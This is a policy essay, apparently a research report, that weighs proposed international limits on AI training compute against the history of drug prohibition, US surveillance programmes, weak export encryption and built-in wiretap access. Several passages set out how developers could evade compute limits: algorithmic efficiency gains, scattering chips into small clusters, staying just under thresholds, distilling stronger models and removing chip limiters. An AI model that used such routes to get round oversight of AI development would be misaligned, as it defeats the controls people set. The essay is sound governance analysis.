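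Other things changed in the years before fentanyl spread. Reason's *How Innovative Responses to Prohibition Set Off a Deadly Fentanyl Explosion* describes a RAND report that stresses new methods of synthesis, cheap international shipping and online sales. Fentanyl is also far cheaper than heroin because chemists can make it in a laboratory year-round, without poppies. In interviews for *As safe as possible*, most users said they preferred the heroin they used to get, but many could no longer find any.

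The most likely explanation is that prohibition gave dealers a constant reason to want a compact drug, and that cheap chemistry and a larger heroin market then allowed fentanyl to take over in the 2010s. Fentanyl kills partly because it is strong, but also because a small mixing error can double a dose without the buyer knowing. A study in Indianapolis found that fatal overdoses rose near the sites of police opioid seizures for up to three weeks afterwards, presumably because users who had lost their regular dealer bought something unfamiliar.

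### What a limit on compute would reward

A limit on the computing operations used to train an AI model makes those operations scarce, much as a ban on a substance makes it expensive to transport in bulk. Developers would therefore look for ways to get more capability from each operation, or to use operations that aren't counted toward the limit.

Better algorithms are the most obvious way for AI development to become less visible, because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that this number falls threefold each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years, a single H100 could do the work of the 16-chip cluster that MIRI's limits would leave unmonitored. After a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations, which is small enough to need no approval, could match what a forbidden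 run of 10^24 operations achieves today.

A later result suggests that small developers gain much less. In late 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT re-examined the same history, over which efficiency seemed to have risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main inventions on small models, added estimates for the rest, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the difference came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, above all the transformer (the design behind today's language models). A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year. If that rate applies to somebody hiding a small cluster, one chip would take more than six years to match what 16 can do now.

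Developers could also scatter their chips. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million, and each would be small enough to stay outside MIRI's monitored facilities. Together they would pass 10^24 operations in about three weeks if they worked as efficiently as chips in one building usually do, though the slow connections between them would make them slightly less efficient. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents, and the chips were busy more than four fifths of the time. That run used about 6 × 10^22 operations, six times MIRI's reporting threshold. Larger models are harder to train this way, because each cluster of 16 H100s has only enough memory to train about 80 billion parameters by ordinary methods.

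Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 blog post defending Plan A, says the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. The post offers this as reassurance, and it is reassuring for a rule that permits very large runs under supervision, but less so for MIRI's much lower limits. The largest runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 operations by public estimates, and 0.1% of that is 5 × 10^23, half of the 10^24 at which MIRI would forbid runs.

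Any fixed threshold also encourages people to stay just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip. An AI developer could plan a run of 9 × 10^23 operations, or train several models separately and combine them. Inspectors would need a rule for when several runs count as one.

Training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers, including its written reasoning, takes far less compute than any of this. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere did this with 1,000 examples from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. Even at their full rated speed, the chips would have performed about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, 1/400 of MIRI's reporting threshold.

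The Stanford team began with an open-weight model whose original training had used more than 10^24 operations, and they had a stronger model to imitate. If governments stopped large training runs, people could keep spreading the abilities of existing models in this way, but they would soon run out of better models to copy.

Existing open-weight models would also become more valuable. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Under MIRI's draft, nobody could legally train comparable models from scratch, but thousands of people already have copies of these. The draft would allow further training of such a model up to 10^23 operations, which gives developers a reason to start from an old model. Developers could also let the model compute for longer on each question, which often improves the answers and which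 a limit on training doesn't restrict. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement relies on training remaining the main source of new capability.

Some users would probably move from a company's model, which the company can monitor and correct, to a downloaded one that nobody monitors. Whether this shift is dangerous depends on what the downloaded models can do when the ban begins.

### The case for restricting research

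MIRI proposes restricting research that lets AI models be trained with less computation. Scher and colleagues describe three ways continued research could defeat controls on chips. Yearly improvements would steadily shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find. A sudden invention could do the same with little warning. The transformer, for example, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also find an approach quite unlike today's that needs few chips.

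If the trend continued for long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them all and say that trying would be wrong. They present the research ban as the way to avoid this, because it would let inspectors concentrate on data centres and let people keep their laptops.

The ban in the draft is meant to be narrow, and it exempts work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. For training runs that need approval, inspectors could allow only methods on an agreed list. An unfamiliar method would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

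MIRI's proposal was inspired by the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *Why a research ban?*, estimates that outlawing the publication of new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and almost every company, and says the police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. MIRI puts the number of people with the relevant skills in the thousands or tens of thousands, so 0.1% would be a few dozen at most. But the 99.9% is a guess, and Prohibition deterred a much smaller share of drinkers. Researchers may be easier to deter than drinkers, since most want salaries, large computers and credit for their ideas, none of which an underground network can easily offer.

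A research ban could also make progress harder to see, much as officials lost track of how much Americans drank during Prohibition in the 1920s. Researchers now publish many of their methods, so governments have some idea how much compute a dangerous model might need. If research continued in secret, it could lower that amount without governments knowing, and inspectors could be enforcing a compute limit that was too high to prevent dangerous models.

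Plan A would have algorithms published and rely on controlling chips instead. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble secretly. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double from today's level, Plan A would cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

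The post considers growth in the number of devices but not a fall in the number needed for training. After three years of threefold improvement, training the same model would take only 0.2 to 0.4% of the world's devices. Plan A therefore depends on its own effort to slow progress in algorithms, and publishing those algorithms makes that effort harder.

People might also get around limits built into redesigned chips, although this would not blind anyone, as poisoned alcohol did. Norris's problem with alcohol applies to chips too, because graphics and AI training use much the same arithmetic. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards designed to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By May 2022 a mining company had released software that removed the limit entirely.

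Both plans would start with a few companies but might eventually cover many more people who do research or own computers, which would require more monitoring. This pressure to widen the rules is the most plausible way the iron law would apply to AI.

### Efficiency without a ban

Much of this progress would happen without a ban. Developers worked on cheaper training during the years when the threefold rate was measured, although no law limited the size of a run, because computing operations cost money. AI is more like legal cannabis than bootleg whisky in that it was already getting stronger without a ban. Counting all of that progress as a harm of the ban would therefore be a mistake.

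A ban might slow progress in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so a limit on compute also limits experiments, and the companies that now pay for most of them would lose their reason to do so. But people who still wanted to build a forbidden system would put more effort into methods that use few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar on a small scale in 2024, when it trained a leading model on Nvidia chips whose connections were slower than normal to satisfy American export rules. Its engineers wrote special code to work around the slow connections, but many of the methods that made the model cheap would have been worth using on any chip. Nobody has measured whether limits on compute speed up or slow down progress in efficiency overall.

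The comparison with drugs also fails because a drug's potency makes it both easier to hide and more dangerous, as with fentanyl, whereas being small does not make an AI model more dangerous. If a small model can do less than the large model it replaces, it is probably safer, even if nobody knows where it is. The worrying case is a hidden model with abilities that only large, supervised projects used to have, and a ban that stopped those projects early enough would leave fewer such abilities to copy.

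Like bootleg liquor, a model trained in secret may be more dangerous than a legal one, even if it is no more capable. Its developers can't ask outsiders to test it, and they would hesitate to report strange behavior. A legal company has more reason to do both. A government could reduce this problem by promising not to prosecute anyone who hands over a model and explains how they made it.

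## Surveillance that outgrew its purpose

Broader rules require more monitoring, and officials can use the information they collect for purposes nobody mentioned when the monitoring began. U.S. officials have long done this. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, intelligence agencies began collecting communications in bulk to find terrorists. They have since used a surveillance power that grew out of that effort against drug traffickers, and FBI agents have searched the data collected under it for information about protesters and political donors.

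Officials claimed new powers in response to an emergency, and secrecy kept outsiders from objecting. Agencies then found other uses for data they already held. Congress renewed the powers several times without good evidence of what they achieved.

### How the NSA came to hold most Americans' phone records

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect communications without court orders, in a programme code-named Stellarwind. The agency collected the content of some international calls and emails, along with bulk records of who had contacted whom. For the first two years, the legal opinions supporting the programme came mainly from one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, and the White House let hardly anyone else in the department read them. When new officials reviewed the opinions in 2004, they decided they could not defend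 part of the programme. Several were ready to resign before Bush agreed to change it.

The administration then moved the programme piece by piece under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. For phone records, it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask the court for business records "relevant" to an investigation. In 2006 the government argued that every American's phone records were relevant because they included records of terrorists' calls, which analysts could find only by searching the whole collection. The court agreed, but wrote no opinion explaining why until August 2013.

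An analyst searched the records by starting from one phone number, called a seed. One of 22 NSA officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that the seed was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see the seed's contacts, the contacts of those numbers, and one further round of contacts. If each number had 75 new contacts, the last round alone would add 75 × 75 × 75 numbers, or about 420,000. Nearly all of them would belong to innocent people, for the same reason that most states flagged on weak evidence are innocent.

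The NSA did not always follow even these rules. In 2009 it admitted to the court that it had been checking new phone records daily against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the suspicion standard.

Congress renewed Section 215 in May 2011, though few members understood how the government was using it. Senator Ron Wyden did understand, and he warned that Americans would be angry when they found out, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying why. Americans found out on June 5, 2013, when the Guardian published the first of the documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The government then confirmed that it was collecting records of most Americans' calls, though not the content of the calls, under court orders renewed about every 90 days, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

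### What the phone records contributed

The NSA's director at first said that surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other activities. That figure included cases from a different programme, and the phone records had played a part in only about a dozen of the 54.

The oversight board, an independent agency with members from both parties, reviewed those cases with access to classified files. It had "not identified a single instance" in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, according to Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*. In one case the records helped find an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver later convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found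 him anyway.

This is strong evidence, because the agencies had every reason to show the board their best cases. But a list of successes leaves out searches that found nothing, which officials said could reassure investigators that a foreign plot had no American branch. That reassurance was worth something, but investigators could usually have got it by asking phone companies about particular numbers. Two of the board's five members disagreed with its recommendation to end the programme.

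The board's majority also found that the programme had no adequate legal basis. Section 215 let the FBI obtain records a business already held, for a specific investigation. The NSA was collecting records of new calls every day without tying them to a particular investigation, and the board found that this bore "almost no resemblance" to what the law described, according to Techdirt. A federal appeals court found the programme unlawful in May 2015. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to get those connected to a particular suspect.

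The narrower programme did little better. In a 2020 report, the board found that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had given the FBI new information only twice, leading to one investigation. Phone companies had also sent the NSA records it had no right to receive. The agency deleted three years of records in 2018 and shut the programme down early the next year.

### Section 702 and the FBI's searches

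Congress turned another part of Stellarwind into law. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) traces Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, to the secret programme. Section 702 lets agencies collect from American companies the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. Once a year the court reviews the government's procedures for choosing targets and handling the data, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, but it does not approve individual targets.

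Agencies had about 89,000 targets in 2013 and, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), an estimated 349,823 in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search the collection for information about Americans without a warrant.

The evidence that Section 702 works is much better than the evidence that the phone-records programme did. In July 2014 the oversight board identified about 30 cases in which Section 702 had provided the first lead to an unknown terrorist or plot. Under Section 702, agencies choose their targets and can read the targets' messages, while the phone-records programme collected call records in bulk without the content of the calls.

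In 2023 the board concluded that the United States was safer with Section 702, but that the government had not shown the searches for Americans to be nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole (IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*). The FBI had struggled to give the board examples of these searches' unique value in criminal investigations, according to passages the Brennan Center collected. So the programme could perhaps have done without these searches, which created much of the risk to Americans, because most of its benefit came from watching foreigners.

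Many of those searches broke the rules. A court opinion made public in May 2023 showed that the FBI had misused the database 278,000 times, as McBrien (2023) reported. Agents had looked up crime victims, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and people arrested at protests after the police killed George Floyd. One search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. FBI officials said they had made significant changes since the court wrote the opinion in April 2022, and the yearly totals in the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* support them:

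| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The FBI has therefore been making about 6% as many searches as it did in 2022. Either most of the earlier searches were unnecessary or agents are now missing useful information, and the totals can't show which.

### Renewal in 2024 and lapse in 2026

When Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2024, an amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House, 212–212. Congress renewed the law for two years, wrote the FBI's tighter approval rules into the statute, and largely stopped agents from searching the data solely to find evidence of a crime.

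The same act widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international production, distribution and financing of drugs that drive overdose deaths. In April 2025 the court approved collection for that purpose. This is purpose creep, because Congress had created the power largely to fight terrorism. But Congress made the change openly when it renewed the power, and the change is easy to defend because overdoses kill far more Americans than terrorists do.

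The law was next due to expire on April 20, 2026. House Republican leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal, then the 18-month renewal President Trump wanted. Both votes failed, and Congress extended the law only to April 30 (New Hampshire Public Radio (2026)). On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that increased penalties for abuse and required the FBI to justify its searches in writing (ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026)). The Senate preferred a short extension, and on April 30 Congress moved the deadline to June 12 (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026)).

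Members had less independent advice than in 2014. Trump had removed the Democrats from the oversight board in January 2025, and by 2026 only one person was left on it. A report by the board's staff strongly supported Section 702. According to a pro-renewal blog post published by Reason (2026), the staff had learned of several threats to life that searches for Americans helped stop, and almost two thirds of the President's Daily Brief contained Section 702 information. The FBI had struggled to provide evidence of the first kind in 2023. The second finding shows that the programme produces a lot of material, but not how much difference that material makes.

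The court had approved another year of collection on March 17, 2026, in an opinion that remained classified. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that senators asked for its release to inform the debate, but the government had not published it by the time the law expired.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12. Democratic leaders had called it "a critical foreign intelligence authority" but refused to renew it without significant reforms (Jeffries, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin*). They also objected that Bill Pulte, a mortgage official Trump had chosen to lead the intelligence agencies, had no relevant experience.

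The surveillance continued after the lapse because existing court orders remain valid until they expire, which lets agencies keep collecting until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026)). Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators had asked the administration to identify what intelligence it might lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. In November, supporters in both parties hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)).

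### The New York police and Muslims

Police in New York also expanded their surveillance after the September 11 attacks, but it produced fewer results. Under a 1985 court settlement, the department could investigate political activity only if it had specific information about a crime. After the attacks it asked a federal judge to loosen the rules, and he did so in 2003.

That year the department created what became known as the Demographics Unit. Plainclothes officers visited cafés, shops and mosques in Muslim neighbourhoods and wrote down who went there and what they talked about. Informants for other parts of the intelligence division reported on sermons and Muslim student groups. The police had no particular reason to suspect most of the people they recorded.

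Associated Press reporters exposed the work in 2011. The next year Thomas Galati, who commanded the intelligence division, testified that the Demographics Unit's reports had not led to a single terrorism investigation in his six years there. Officials argued that knowing these neighbourhoods would help them find a terrorist quickly, and other parts of the division did build cases against suspects. But Galati's testimony is hard to dismiss, because he was defending the department in a lawsuit.

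The department closed the unit in 2014. Two years later the city's police inspector general examined a sample of the intelligence division's investigations of political activity. More than 95% concerned Muslims or activity linked to Islam. The department often failed to enforce the time limits on these investigations, and in over half of them officers had kept investigating after their authorisation expired.

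### Whether surveillance changes what people read

Surveillance may also lead people who are never investigated to avoid lawful reading or conversation for fear of attracting attention. This chilling effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the searches people decide not to make. The leaks of June 2013 gave researchers a chance to measure it, because millions of people learned about the surveillance at the same time.

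In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after that moment. His data ran from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising, but after June 2013 they dropped by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the measure, and kept declining. Comparison groups of articles showed no similar change.

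The timing suggests a link to the leaks, but the study has no comparison group of readers who had not heard the news. English Wikipedia has readers all over the world, and Penney could not tell which of them stayed away. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would make the later fall look larger. The bombing does not explain the longer decline after June as easily.

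In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared how often people in the United States and its main trading partners searched Google for 282 terms before and after June 2013. Online raters judged how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government or embarrass them in front of friends. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell. Outside the United States, searches for some personally sensitive terms also fell.

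Their design is better than Penney's in one respect, because they compared sensitive and ordinary search terms in many countries at once. However, Google publishes an index of popularity, not the number of searches, and some worried users may have switched to other search engines instead of stopping those searches. The declines were also fairly small.

Both studies measured the effect of learning about surveillance. Before June 2013 the phone-records programme could hardly have deterred anyone, because it was secret. The leaks that frightened readers also led to reform. A public AI monitoring system might discourage people more from the first day but leave less room for hidden abuse.

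Neither study covers the people watched most closely. *Mapping Muslims* (2013), by researchers and civil rights groups, draws on interviews with 57 Muslims in New York. Many said they avoided political talk, mosques or student groups because an informant might be present. The interviewers opposed the policing and did not choose people at random, so the interviews can't show how common this was. But they suggest the effect is much stronger for people who think the police are watching them in particular.

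### Do emergency powers ever recede?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but never all the way back. Agencies and contractors come to depend on the new powers and lobby to keep them, and the public gets used to them. Higgs called this a ratchet. The surveillance powers adopted after 2001 offer a mixed test:

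| Power | Started | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | Ended in 2015 |
| Section 215's broad access to business records | 2001 | Expired in March 2020 |
| New York's Demographics Unit | 2003 | Closed in 2014 |
| Section 702 | 2008 | Lapsed in June 2026, with collection allowed until March 2027 |

Such powers can recede, sometimes fully. When Section 215's broader wording expired in 2020, the law on business records went back to roughly what it had been before the attacks, except for investigations already under way. Prohibition, which also expanded federal power, ended completely.

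The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, that agencies often have another source of information when they lose one. The government can buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and the groups that opposed a quick renewal of Section 702 also wanted Congress to stop these warrantless purchases. Under the narrower business-records law, the number of phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers collected rose from 63,260 in 2024 to 268,369 in 2025. There is surely more surveillance now than in 2000, but some of that growth would have happened without the attacks because people now leave far more records on company computers.

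Outsiders had learned about each of the powers that ended, and somebody with access to the files had found little or no benefit. Section 215 also had an expiry date, so Congress had to act to keep it. Section 702 has more evidence in its favour and has lasted longer, so evidence seems to matter eventually. But nobody independent reviewed the phone records programme until about twelve years had passed and someone had illegally leaked it.

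### Whether chip rules would lead to a surveillance state

When Plan A appeared, several critics said its rules on AI chips would create a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered in July 2026 that Americans already live with very similar rules for medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these medicines and the pharmacies that buy them must register with the government and accept inspections. Plan A would require the same of chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts about their training runs and be able to prove which programs they were running.

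Alexander contrasts the medicine rules with the ban on cocaine, whose enforcement led to no-knock raids and to searches of people who had never used the drug. He thinks the medicine rules mostly avoided such harm because the government could pressure a few registered firms. Chip firms are fewer and bigger, so he expects enforcement to be easier still. He guesses that the chip rules would make the industry one of the most tightly regulated in America, up from about average, and raise prices by a few percent.

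Alexander admits that Plan A has substantial drawbacks. It would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, and it might require a temporary tax on consumer computers if production grew very fast. But he says that neither measure requires anyone to search people's homes or computers.

A former adviser to the US government on AI chip export controls has argued against strict control of the world's computing power. Supporters of strict control often compare chips to uranium, which governments already track. The adviser replies that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel and the power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, like other computer chips, so in the adviser's view strict controls on them would intrude on the privacy of ordinary people and businesses. The adviser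 spent months looking for a technical way to identify only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

The adviser worries more that whoever ran such a system would control a resource the whole economy needs and could use it to stay in power permanently. The danger is greater when democracies are already weakening, and the result could be worse than human extinction if it involved vast suffering. The adviser still supports some export controls and customer checks, so the dispute is about how strict the rules should be.

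The comparison with medicines is less reassuring than Alexander makes it sound, because the licensing of medicines created a record of ordinary people's private lives that an agency then used for investigations. As he mentions, pharmacies must record each sale to a patient in a state database that doctors can read. Oregon required police to get a court order before seeing its database, but the federal Drug Enforcement Administration demanded records with subpoenas that no judge had approved. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency did not have to follow Oregon's requirement.

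However, the uranium comparison fails in a way that partly helps Alexander's case. Inspectors could check data centres much as they check power stations. If the rules cover only very large training runs, inspectors need to know how many chips a company has and what it trains on them, but they don't need to read what a customer asks the finished model. The methods described earlier for checking a run without seeing its contents, such as fingerprints and sealed computers, are meant for this kind of inspection. They are immature, but they give some reason to doubt the adviser's conclusion that no such method exists.

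The comparison with power stations doesn't hold if governments also want to control what people do with finished models. Unlike a reactor's electricity, which nobody can make into a bomb, an AI service might help someone plan an attack on a hospital's computers. To prevent that, someone has to look at what users ask. MIRI's proposed ban on research would also require monitoring individuals, which Plan A would mostly avoid.

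Alexander is right only if dangerous AI continues to require rare chips in large buildings and governments stick to Plan A's limits. If better algorithms let ordinary computers do the same work, governments will have reason to regulate more than a few large firms. Plan A also calls for AI companies to keep no record of consumers' conversations, but the US and Chinese governments would both find such records useful and could drop that rule while keeping the rest. Alexander has a similar worry, that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and skip those that spread it.

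The adviser's argument holds only if inspectors can't control training without seeing how everyone uses the chips, and if officials would turn this access against the public. The history of Section 702 gives the second claim decent support, although Congress and the courts did force the FBI to change. The argument also requires that having no deal be less dangerous. Alexander argues that without a deal, one company or government could win the AI race and gain far more power than a chip regulator would have. Plan A predicts that under its proposal, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. Both sides fear concentrated power but disagree about who would end up with it.

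On chips alone, Alexander has the better argument for now, because the rules would cover a few companies that already deal with regulators constantly. The adviser's warning applies more strongly to the later stages of either plan, when officials who had failed to stop some dangerous use would ask for more access.

### Who already watches chip buyers and chatbot users

Alexander adds that the Trump administration imposed several comparable rules in January 2026 and almost nobody noticed. Chipmakers had to check their customers' identities, much as banks do, and make sure those customers checked their own customers. An outside laboratory had to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the makers claimed, and customers had to meet physical security standards. These rules show that the industry can tolerate such checks. But they were conditions for selling certain chips to China, so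 they are weak evidence of how Americans would react to a register of domestic buyers.

An earlier proposal, made by the Commerce Department in January 2024, came closer to monitoring use. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It did not involve reading everyday conversations, which suggests that such a narrow rule is at least possible to write. But it would also have created a list of foreign customers that other agencies might want to see.

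Companies already monitor conversations with chatbots for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, trained staff review the conversation and may refer an imminent threat to the police. After a shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible and imminent plan. Canada's AI minister then summoned OpenAI executives to discuss when they should report users.

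That case could easily lead to more reporting, because eight people might be alive if OpenAI had called the police. If companies lower their threshold for reporting, they will probably report many more people who would never have hurt anyone, for the same reason that the NSA's searches reached so many innocent callers. Those people would probably not know why the police had come.

A lawsuit has also shown how stored conversations can be put to new uses. In May 2025 a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. That requirement ended in September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The judge had a legitimate reason for each order, but none of the users had agreed to let their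 chats be used in a copyright dispute. Deleting conversations promptly would protect users better than promising to use them for only one purpose.

Proving that surveillance works would be even harder for an AI control regime than it was for the NSA. The oversight board could review a dozen terrorism cases to see what the phone records had added. If nobody builds superintelligence under a treaty, reviewers might not know whether the monitoring prevented it or nobody was close. They could still count the violations that each kind of monitoring uncovered and assess whether inspectors would have found them by other means.

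Expiry dates, which helped end Section 215, are riskier for limits on AI training. Agencies lose a source of intelligence for a few months when a surveillance law lapses, but if a training limit lapsed while Congress argued over it, companies or rival governments could start previously forbidden runs the next day and finish some before Congress settled the matter. Legislators could reduce this danger by setting expiry dates for the powers to collect data on people but not for the training limits.

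## Access built in for the authorities

Some controls require companies to build products that officials can read, track or switch off. Other people can learn to use that access, sometimes long after the government has stopped wanting it.

### Weak encryption for foreign customers

In the early 1990s US law treated encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 the government readily approved products with secret keys of up to 40 bits. It also set a 512-bit limit on public keys, which two computers can use to agree on a secret key over an open line. The government wanted American intelligence agencies to be able to keep reading foreign messages. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and gave most of the world one with 40-bit keys.

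Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an eavesdropper with many computers to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. At that rate a 128-bit key would have taken him more than 10^24 years.

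The amount of intelligence the limits preserved is secret. The limits did not keep strong encryption away from foreigners, who could download it or buy it from companies outside the United States. The government gradually raised the limit to 56 bits, and it dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

Many server programs still had the weak encryption methods switched on after 2000. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers compare the encryption methods they support and pick one. Programmers had included the weak "export" methods so that American servers could connect with foreign browsers. Removing them then might have shut out customers with old browsers, and keeping them seemed harmless because modern browsers never requested them.

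In March 2015 researchers in France and Spain and at Microsoft announced an attack called FREAK, described in *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015). An attacker between the browser and the server, such as someone who controls a café's wifi, alters the browser's opening message so that it requests the export mode. The server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject a key it never requested, but bugs caused browsers from Apple, Google and Microsoft to accept it. Breaking such a key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. Many servers reused one key until they restarted, so an attacker who broke it could read many connections.

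Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) described Logjam, a similar attack on another way of agreeing keys. The flaw was in the protocol itself, so even browsers without FREAK's bugs were at risk. Most of the calculation needed to break a connection depends only on a large prime number, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

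Researchers scanned the internet to count the servers that still accepted the weak modes:

| Attack | Servers scanned | Share accepting the weak mode |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | Secure websites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% |
| FREAK | All secure web servers | 26.3% |
| Logjam | Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 8.4% |
| Logjam | Secure websites with certificates that browsers trust | 3.4% |
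| Logjam | Mail servers offering encryption | 14.8% |

The servers vulnerable to FREAK included the one behind the National Security Agency's public website. The limit on encryption, which was meant to expose foreigners' messages, had put that site's visitors at risk too.

There is no public evidence that criminals used either attack, though eavesdropping leaves few traces. An attacker had to control part of the connection, and the victim had to be using a vulnerable browser. Browser makers fixed the problem quickly. Programmers share the blame because they could have deleted the export modes fifteen years earlier, but they would have had little reason to write those modes without the export rules.

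### Wiretaps in the telephone network

Police once tapped a telephone by attaching equipment to its line. Digital switches and mobile phones made this harder, so in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. It requires telephone companies to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the authorities. Regulators extended this requirement to broadband and many internet telephone services in 2005.

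Law enforcement has a good case for built-in access. A judge's order to tap a kidnapper's phone is useless if the phone company can't carry it out. Without built-in access, police would probably hack more suspects' phones, which would give them a reason to keep software flaws secret. Court-ordered wiretaps are also much narrower than collecting everybody's phone records. American courts approve a few thousand wiretaps a year in criminal cases, and investigators must normally show probable cause and explain why other methods would not work. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act also requires a phone company employee to activate each tap inside the company's switches, so police can't do it alone.

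In Greece, intruders used software built for lawful wiretaps to spy on the government. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case. An update in 2003 had added the software to Vodafone Greece's switches, but Vodafone had not bought the companion program that manages and logs the taps. In 2004 the intruders planted a program in the switches that used the wiretap software to duplicate calls and send the copies to 14 prepaid mobile phones. They listened to the calls of about 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and several ministers.

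In January 2005 the intruders updated their program, and the update stopped some text messages from arriving. Engineers investigating the fault found the program that March. Vodafone removed it before investigators could use it to trace the phones. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant in 2015 for a former American embassy official, but no court has convicted anyone of the tapping.

The role of the wiretap systems is less clear in the Chinese intrusion known as Salt Typhoon. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had reached the systems that American telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The next month the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that law enforcement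 had requested under court orders. China could use such information to learn which of its spies the United States was watching.

The agencies did not say that the hackers had broken in through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls. Later official guidance describes known flaws in routers and other network equipment that companies had failed to fix. The hackers would probably have got into the networks and taken call records even without the 1994 law.

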